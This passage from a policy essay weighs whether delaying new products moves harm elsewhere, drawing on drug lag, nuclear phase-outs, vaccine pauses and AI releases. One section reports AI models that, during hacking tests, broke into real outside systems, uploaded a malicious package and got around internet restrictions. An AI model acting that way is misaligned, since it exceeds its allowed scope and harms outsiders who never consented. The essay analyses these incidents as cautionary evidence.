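Yamada and colleagues suggest that Japan may have been "free-riding" on safety data from other countries. They expected this to become harder as companies began to develop drugs for the whole world at once. ASPE's figures support this, as Japan now gets new drugs only about nine months after the United States on average. If each year of delay lowers the risk of a safety notice by 10%, a nine-month wait would lower it by about 8%. The shorter wait also spares Japanese patients most of the harm of waiting, which must have been considerable when useful drugs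 arrived six years late.

### What people use instead

The harm from substitutes is hard to measure for a product that nobody has used yet. Economists could measure it for nuclear power because Japan and Germany shut down reactors that had been running for decades.

After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Germany closed eight of its 17 nuclear reactors that year and two more by 2017. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, used hourly records and machine learning to predict how much electricity each German power plant would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports mostly replaced the lost nuclear power. They estimated that the extra pollution from German plants killed about 1,100 people a year and that the closures cost $12.2 billion a year in total, with pollution deaths making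 up more than 70% of that cost.

In return, Germans had a lower risk of a nuclear accident and less waste to store. Jarvis and colleagues value this benefit at $0.2 billion a year, which is equivalent to preventing about 25 deaths a year at their value of $7.9 million per life. On these figures, closing the reactors moved risk from people who lived near them to people who breathed smoke from coal plants, and the expected harm it added was about 40 times the expected harm it removed.

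The number of deaths is uncertain, because nobody can identify the victims of one power plant's smoke. The estimate of 1,100 comes from the plants' reported emissions and earlier research on how such emissions affect health. In a second estimate, based on readings from nearby pollution monitors, the damage from deaths was about half as large, equivalent to roughly 540 deaths a year. That estimate covers only people within 20 kilometers of a plant, which is one reason to expect a lower figure.

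The closures may also have encouraged investment in wind and solar power. When Jarvis and colleagues assumed that Germany built renewable plants faster because of the closures, their estimate of the annual cost fell only to $10.4 billion. The version they published in 2022 still finds that coal and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. emLab's *Out of phase*, a summary from the University of California, Santa Barbara, now puts the health costs at €3 billion to €8 billion a year.

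The hardest objection to answer is that an average is a poor way to judge a possible catastrophe. A cautious government might accept many deaths from pollution to avoid even a small chance of evacuating a region. Jarvis and colleagues therefore calculated how likely an accident would have to be for the closures to pay off. They assumed that the reactors would otherwise have closed ten years later, so the policy would cost about $250 billion over 21 years. They also assumed that an accident like Fukushima would cost $750 billion, the highest estimate they cite. For the closures to break even, the chance of such an accident in Germany over those 21 years would have to be one in three.

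If the closures cost only €3 billion a year, the lowest figure in the later summary, the chance would still have to be about 10%. The usual estimates of accident and waste costs imply a chance of less than 1%. The first eight reactors to close were older and may have been more dangerous than average, but they would have to be far more dangerous to raise the chance to 10%.

Japan's reactor shutdowns after the Fukushima accident caused harm mainly by raising electricity prices. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) found that as power companies burned more imported fuel, prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions, people used less electricity, and more of them died in very cold weather. The paper estimates at least 1,280 additional deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 large cities with 28% of Japan's population, more than the roughly 1,200 deaths that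 another estimate attributed to the evacuation around Fukushima.

This comparison doesn't settle whether Japan should have kept its reactors running. Closing them could only prevent future accidents, so the deaths from cold should be weighed against the deaths another accident might have caused, multiplied by its probability. Electricity prices may also not be the only cause of the deaths from cold, because the government was urging people to save electricity. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) links these campaigns to more deaths on very hot days, when people used less air conditioning. On the other hand, an estimate based on electricity prices leaves out any deaths from the extra pollution.

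Both countries withdrew a technology they already depended on. Unlike delaying a new technology, this makes people worse off than before. Germany's coal plants burned more coal because the reactors closed, whereas a city that delays self-driving cars continues to have about as many crashes as it did before.

The second difference is that German officials already had decades of records on their reactors, so closing them was unlikely to reveal much about their safety. Delaying a new drug or car, by contrast, may expose a hidden defect. The nuclear studies are therefore good evidence that a substitute can be much more dangerous than the product it replaces, but they don't show that delaying new products usually does more harm than good.

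Regulators could use the method of Jarvis and colleagues, who identified which power plants produced more and then estimated the damage from each. A regulator delaying a drug could find out what patients take in the meantime and how often it harms them.

### Accidents in the developer's own tests

Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests of their hacking ability. The models had instructions saying they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public collection of software.

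Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) attributes the break-ins partly to the models' behavior, because they discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to conceal what they had done. British government testers reported another incident, separate from these four.

Other companies had similar accidents. Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered another company's systems during testing, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) reports that Google's model did the same to three companies. The July break-in at Hugging Face, which involved OpenAI's models, also happened during an internal test.

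Withholding a model from the public can't prevent accidents during testing, and a longer delay may cause more of them if the company fills the time with riskier tests. Suppose a model breaks out once in every 10,000 test runs. A company that runs 40,000 tests instead of 20,000 should expect four accidents instead of two. The extra tests might still be worthwhile, because a fault that testers miss could cause far more accidents once millions of people use the model.

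Delay probably didn't move most of this harm from users to outsiders, because developers would test their models for hacking ability even if they planned to release them immediately. Nobody outside the companies can work out how much harm a delay adds, because that requires knowing how many tests the companies ran and how much damage each accident did.

Testing the models put at risk the companies whose systems they entered. Those companies had not agreed to take part, just as Elaine Herzberg had not agreed to take part in Uber's test. Customers can decide whether to use a new product and get some benefit from it, but outsiders get neither the choice nor the benefit. That is a good reason to hold tests to a high standard of safety even when no customer is involved.

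Isolating the tests properly reduces the harm without moving it to anyone else, and can be much quicker than postponing a release. But one barrier may not be enough, as OpenAI's accident in September showed when a model got around its internet restrictions.

### Whether anyone learns from the harm

Moving a risk is easier to defend when other people learn from the result, as Fujikawa and Ono's data show happened in Japan. Of the 119 drugs that received a safety notice there, 38 received their first one without any Japanese case, so regulators were evidently acting on cases abroad or on problems with similar drugs. Japanese notices were also more likely after the FDA had strengthened its own warnings about a drug.

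Such lessons don't always apply in another country. Ono reports that drugs tested in a Japanese dose-finding study had about 60% fewer drug-related deaths in Japan after launch than drugs without such a study. A country that relies entirely on data from foreign patients may learn that a drug is dangerous without learning what dose is right for its own population. This is a reason for companies to run some local trials, and for doctors to watch the first local patients closely even if the drug has been on sale elsewhere for years.

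People usually learn much less from harm caused by substitutes than from harm caused by the new product. Researchers already know that coal smoke kills, so another thousand deaths add little to that knowledge. The same is true of most crashes by human drivers. When a delay exposes people to a familiar danger, only the harm it prevents or the information it reveals about the new product can make up for their injuries.

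Accidents in AI tests can help other developers, but only if companies publish enough detail. A company that reads about a rival's configuration mistake can check its own tests for the same one. If the rival keeps the mistake secret, the second company may repeat it and harm another outsider. A company that holds back a model while its rivals catch up can also learn from their accidents, as Japan learned from foreign patients, if the rivals disclose them. Drug regulators publish their warnings, but AI companies have no general duty to tell one another what went wrong.

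## Whether delay costs or protects public trust

Carpenter thinks people trust officials who take their time, while Cowen thinks visible hesitation frightens the public. Researchers could test these views in the spring of 2021, when health authorities in Europe and the United States suspended COVID-19 vaccines that millions of people had already received.

The answer depends on whose trust we mean, and trust in what. People can lose confidence in a vaccine but think better of the regulator that investigated it, or stop trusting one company but keep using its rival's product. They may also tell a pollster one thing and do another when a clinic offers them an appointment. For public health, the number of people who get vaccinated matters most, but attitudes are easier to measure, so most studies are surveys.

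The suspensions also differ from a delay before launch because they came with alarming news about a product already in use. Some people would have reacted to the news even if officials had done nothing.

### Ten days without Johnson & Johnson

On April 13, 2021, the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended pausing use of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine while they investigated six cases of a rare and dangerous type of blood clot. They lifted the pause ten days later.

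Confidence in the Johnson & Johnson vaccine fell immediately after the U.S. paused its use. *Did U.S. pause on Johnson & Johnson vaccine help or harm vaccine confidence?* (Jacobson, 2021) describes polls in which the share of Americans who thought the vaccine was safe dropped from 52% to 37%. In SurveyMonkey's *Poll*, which covered unvaccinated adults who wanted a vaccine, the share willing to take Johnson & Johnson's fell from 47% to 19% in about a week. KFF, a health research organization, found no significant change in views of the vaccine's safety after the U.S. lifted the pause.

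The doubts were mostly limited to the paused vaccine. Ratings of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines held steady in the polls that Jacobson describes, and SurveyMonkey found that demand for them was stable or slightly higher. In another poll, 88% of those who had heard of the pause called it responsible.

A few days into the pause in Johnson & Johnson vaccinations, the COVID States Project, a group of universities, resurveyed 1,143 people who had not yet been vaccinated. Northwestern University's *Attitudes toward vaccination more favorable after J and J vaccine pause* (2021) reports that their intentions had barely changed, with a slight shift toward vaccination.

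Salmon, Schuh and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome*, used daily internet surveys of 56,193 unvaccinated people from two weeks before the pause to three weeks after it. The share who were hesitant about or opposed to vaccination rose by 0.7 percentage points a day before the pause and by 0.4 points a day during it, then leveled off.

Much of that rise probably came from eager people getting vaccinated and leaving the group, rather than from people changing their minds. Those still unvaccinated were more reluctant on average. Multiplying their hesitant share by the unvaccinated share of all respondents removes most of this effect. By that rough calculation, hesitant people made up 42% of all respondents before the pause, 43% during it and 40% afterwards.

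Salmon and colleagues also gave people a short description of the safety problem and asked whether it changed their views, and 43% of the unvaccinated said they were less willing to take the Pfizer or Moderna vaccine. Asking people whether news has changed their mind tends to exaggerate the change, which may explain why this figure looks inconsistent with the polls. Mishra and Dexter (2024), in *Response of Unvaccinated US Adults to Official Information About the Pause*, used a question format designed to reduce this exaggeration, and about three-quarters of their 557 participants reported no change in their intention to take the other vaccines.

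People's reactions to the pause depended heavily on whether they already trusted the CDC. Among those who did, 47% said the pause increased their trust in the vaccine safety system and 13% said it reduced it. Among those who didn't, 19% said it increased their trust and 52% said it reduced it. So Carpenter and Cowen may each be right about different people.

The main contrary evidence comes from an undergraduate thesis, *Modeling Vaccination as a Diffusion Process* (Kohler, 2022). Kohler modeled how vaccination would have spread without the pause and estimated that 11 million more Americans (about 4% of adults) would have had a first dose by mid-June. Kohler estimated that the missing vaccinations could have led to as many as 500 extra deaths from infections in the following nine weeks, far more than the fatal clots the pause probably prevented.

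Vaccinations slowed sharply after the pause, but by then about half of adults had already had a shot, and the most eager people had gone first. Kohler found a similar decline for every manufacturer's vaccine and interprets it as a sign that doubt had spread, but the same pattern would also appear if clinics were running out of willing people. Because the pause applied to the whole country, the estimate depends on the model's prediction of what would have happened without it.

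### Europe's AstraZeneca suspensions

Europe is a better comparison because some countries kept using the AstraZeneca vaccine. In mid-March 2021, most of the EU suspended it after reports of blood clots. On March 18, the European Medicines Agency announced that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks, and most countries resumed using it within days.

YouGov's *Perceived safety drops substantially in France, Germany, Spain and Italy* compares polls from before and after those four countries suspended the vaccine. It also covers Britain, which didn't suspend it.

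| Country | Thought AstraZeneca's vaccine safe, February | March |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 81% | 77% |
| Spain | 59% | 38% |
| Italy | 54% | 36% |
| Germany | 43% | 32% |
| France | 33% | 23% |

The contrast fits Cowen's view, although the British had trusted the vaccine more from the start. Ratings of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines didn't fall in any of the countries.

On April 7, the British regulator acknowledged a possible link between the vaccine and extremely rare clots. In a survey that Medical Xpress (2021) describes, 17% of Britons interviewed earlier that month believed that the vaccine caused clots, compared with 31% of those interviewed afterwards. The vaccine does occasionally cause clots, so some loss of confidence is just people learning about a real risk, and a regulator can't avoid that loss without hiding the facts.

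Only one of these studies compares actual vaccination rates across countries. Jain and Lorgelly (2022), in *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe*, compared 19 countries that paused the vaccine with nine that didn't, using data up to early May. After adjustment for vaccine supplies and other differences, the pause was associated with a fall of 0.5 percentage points in the share of adults who had received a first dose of any vaccine, a difference small enough that chance could easily explain it.

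This is reassuring but not conclusive. The paper's significance test implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so the study can't rule out an effect as large as the one Kohler estimated for the United States. It also leaves out Denmark and Norway, which never resumed using the vaccine. And doses were still scarce that spring, so other people could take the appointments that some refused.

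In *Information and vaccine hesitancy*, Agosti, Toffolutti and colleagues (2022) compared the vaccination intentions of 35,390 survey respondents in 17 countries that suspended the vaccine and 11 that didn't. Hesitancy about COVID-19 vaccination rose by five to seven percentage points more in the countries that suspended the vaccine. But the survey recruited people mainly through Facebook and covered less than two weeks after the suspensions.

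The effect may not have lasted much longer than that. Carrieri, Guthmuller and Wübker (2023), in *Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy*, tracked a similar European sample week by week through April. Hesitancy rose by four points in the week after the suspensions, then mostly returned to its earlier level. It hardly changed among people with high trust in science, but rose by over eight points more among everyone else. This resembles the American split over the CDC.

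Petersen, Jørgensen and Lindholt (2021), in *Did the European suspension of the AstraZeneca vaccine decrease vaccine acceptance*, used daily data from eight Western countries and found that acceptance fell in several of them, partly in response to suspensions elsewhere. If so, suspensions also reduced acceptance in countries that kept using the vaccine, and comparing those countries with the ones that suspended it understates the total effect on acceptance.

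In Denmark, one of the first countries to suspend the AstraZeneca vaccine, researchers surveyed the same 1,491 people in February and again after the suspension in March. Both times, 89% were willing to get vaccinated, according to ScienceNews.dk's *Sustained COVID-19 vaccine willingness despite Oxford-AstraZeneca pause*. *The impact of the AstraZeneca suspensions on the public's vaccination intentions* (de Vries, Claassen and colleagues, 2022) likewise found no significant change in general intentions in the Netherlands, but trust in the government's vaccination campaign fell by 0.2 on a five-point scale. This is one of the few direct measurements of trust in the authorities rather than in a vaccine.

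Uptake of the suspended vaccine fell much more. Italy halted AstraZeneca for four days. VoxEU's *Perceived risk and vaccine hesitancy* reports that when vaccination resumed, daily AstraZeneca doses were 55% below the level expected from the trend in Pfizer doses, and 58% below it two weeks later. Some people who refused AstraZeneca took Pfizer instead, so the gap overstates how many people went without a vaccine. It also counts those who switched twice, as a lost AstraZeneca dose and as an extra Pfizer dose.

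South Africa was giving health workers only Johnson & Johnson's vaccine when it followed the American pause, so it had no alternative to offer them. According to Absolutely Maybe's *So What Was the Impact of Those Covid Vax Safety Pauses?*, a review of 12 studies, the country lost two weeks just as a new wave of infections was beginning. The review concludes that the pauses did little to increase general hesitancy, but that there was too little research on trust in regulators to draw a conclusion.

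### The dengue vaccine in the Philippines

Going too fast can do far more damage. In April 2016, the Philippine government began giving schoolchildren Dengvaxia, a new vaccine against dengue, a mosquito-borne disease. More than 800,000 children had received it by November 2017, when its maker, Sanofi Pasteur, warned that it could make dengue more severe in people who had not had the disease before vaccination. The government suspended the program.

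The Philippines had been among the ten countries with the highest confidence in vaccines in 2015, according to *Medical knowledge, political tension, and social relevance*. Heidi Larson and colleagues (Human Vaccines & Immunotherapeutics, 2018) compared national surveys from before and after the warning:

| Strongly agreed that vaccines are | 2015 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Important | 93% | 32% |
| Safe | 82% | 21% |
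| Effective | 82% | 22% |

The questions were about vaccines in general, so the doubt had spread well beyond Dengvaxia. Vaccination rates fell, and outbreaks of measles and polio followed. Confidence seemed to be recovering by 2020. For *Acceptability of the dengue vaccination among parents in urban poor communities* (2018), Valido, Laksanawati and Utarini interviewed 12 people in Quezon City around the time of the warning and held discussions with 41 more in January 2018. Parents regretted having had their children vaccinated, and they trusted public institutions less than before. The sample is too small to show how common this was.

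The surveys have no comparison country and can't separate the effect of the hasty launch from that of the abrupt suspension. The vaccine's danger was also not the only cause of the collapse, since politicians fought over who was to blame and news reports spread false claims. But confidence in vaccines in general fell by about 60 percentage points, while Agosti et al. and Carrieri et al. found that general hesitancy about COVID-19 vaccination rose by only four to seven points after the European suspensions. Hundreds of thousands of parents had just learned that they might have endangered a healthy child by a vaccination they couldn't undo, whereas the American pause began after six cases of clotting, and people could choose another vaccine.

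Delaying Sanofi's dengue vaccine would have protected Filipino children only if the company had used the time to find out who was at risk from it. The dengue specialist Scott Halstead and a colleague warned of the danger in 2016. Sanofi eventually identified who was at risk by retesting blood from people in its earlier trials, which it could have done before the school program began. Launching a year later without those tests might have led to the same scandal.

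### After the Cruise crash

*To get the most out of self-driving cars, tap the brakes* (Barkenbus, 2018) argues that a steady stream of crashes from a hurried rollout could also turn the public against self-driving cars for good, as happened with nuclear power and genetically modified crops. Barkenbus recommended expanding the use of driver assistance first, so that people could get used to automation.

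The Cruise crash of October 2023 was the kind of event he feared, but surveys show no lasting national backlash. AAA, the American drivers' organization, surveys people each January about fully self-driving vehicles. The share who were afraid of them rose from 55% in 2022 to 68% in 2023, months before the crash, then fell to 66% in 2024 and 61% in 2025. An annual survey could miss a brief reaction, and few respondents live in a city with robotaxis.

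In San Francisco, where the crash happened, support for driverless cars rose from 44% of voters in 2023 to 67% in July 2025, according to GrowSF, a local political group that favors them. By then many residents had ridden in a Waymo or saw the cars every day. Familiarity may have won people over, as Barkenbus hoped, but it came from driverless cars themselves rather than from driver assistance.

Regulators also distinguished between the companies. They suspended Cruise's permits partly because they believed it had misrepresented what happened. Just over four months later, in March 2024, California's utilities commission let Waymo expand its paid service to Los Angeles and the San Francisco Peninsula, despite objections from local officials. Cruise's loss of trust didn't stop its main rival from expanding. But one case can't show what would have happened if Waymo had also had a serious crash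 that winter.

### Was GPT-2 a false alarm?

When OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019, critics accused it of exaggerating the danger to get attention. The decision did attract attention, and the flood of machine-written propaganda OpenAI had warned about never came to light. But OpenAI said at the outset that it wasn't sure the decision was right. It then gave outside researchers access to the larger versions and published the evidence that eventually reassured it. A company seeking only publicity could have skipped most of that work. Still, a sincere precaution can also bring good publicity, so we can't infer OpenAI's motive from the fact that it benefited.

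A precaution can be sensible even if no disaster follows, since precautions against unlikely dangers usually turn out not to have been needed. But people may stop listening to warnings when the danger rarely arrives, and there is some evidence of this for tornadoes. Simmons and Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of past warnings had been false.

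No published survey seems to have measured trust in OpenAI, or in warnings about AI, before and after the delayed release of GPT-2, so whether it had a comparable effect is unknown. Most people had never heard of OpenAI then, so any loss of trust was probably limited to AI researchers and journalists. The claim that the episode made later warnings less credible is plausible but conjecture.

### What people tell pollsters about AI

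Most Americans say they want AI companies to slow down. In Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77% of respondents wanted companies to go slowly and get AI right, while 23% wanted them to hurry even if they made mistakes. Balara (2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.

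Those polls offered only two answers. When pollsters add a middle answer, the majority is smaller but still clear. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (February 2026) reports that 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% that the pace was about right and 2% that it was too slow. Around the start of June, YouGov (2026) found that 65% said "too quickly", including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents. In an earlier YouGov poll, described in TechRadar's *New study finds most Americans think the pace of AI development*, the figure was 71%.

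Most of these questions are about how fast AI is advancing, and a person may answer "too quickly" while thinking of jobs or electricity bills rather than when a chatbot is released. People also don't always act on such answers, as the rush to use GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 suggests.

People's wish for caution doesn't show how a delay would affect their trust. They might admire a company that postpones a model, or they might conclude that the model is dangerous and distrust the whole industry. The vaccine studies suggest that the reaction would depend on whether people already trusted whoever ordered the delay. That may be a problem for AI. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a January poll in which only 36% of voters were confident that the federal government could regulate AI properly.

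### Reasons, findings and end dates

How officials explain a pause can influence the public's reaction. The CDC's web page about the Johnson & Johnson vaccine mentioned "a small number of reports" of clots. When Mishra and Dexter asked people who had just read the page to guess the number, more than half guessed 100 or more, a mistake the agency could have prevented by giving the actual number, six. People who understood the page better were less likely to reject vaccination, although they may have been more favorable to it already.

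Petersen, Bor and colleagues (PNAS, 2021) ran experiments in which more than 13,000 Danes and Americans read different descriptions of a hypothetical COVID-19 vaccine. Clear information about the vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance didn't make people more willing to take it, and it reduced their trust. Because the researchers assigned the descriptions at random, this is the strongest evidence that openness protects trust in a regulator even when it reduces confidence in the product.

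Some evidence also suggests that publishing the result of an investigation helps restore trust. *Can a supranational medicines agency restore trust after vaccine suspensions?* (2022) uses a survey in Luxembourg and nearby areas that happened to be under way when the EMA made its statement on March 18. Willingness to get vaccinated had been falling steeply, but was substantially higher among people who answered just after the statement than among those who answered just before. However, most countries reinstated the vaccine almost immediately, so people may have responded to that rather than to the EMA's findings. Johnson & Johnson's safety ratings didn't recover in the KFF poll, which suggests that an official all-clear doesn't always repair a product's reputation.

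None of these studies tested a pause with a fixed end date. The pauses that did little lasting damage to people's general willingness to be vaccinated were short, but they also took place in countries with other vaccines, and the authorities explained them publicly. A promised date might reassure people that officials have a plan. It might also push officials to finish before they have an answer, as Carpenter believes happens at the FDA, and announcing an extension could cause more alarm than giving no date at all. It may be safer for officials to set a date for publishing whatever investigators have found by then, without promising that the product will return.

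Researchers could test how delay affects trust in AI with the method that Petersen, Bor and colleagues used. They could tell randomly chosen people that a company had postponed a model, and vary whether the announcement included a reason, an end date or test results. They could then ask separately about trust in the model, the company and its regulator. They could also measure behavior by offering participants free access to the model and recording who used it.
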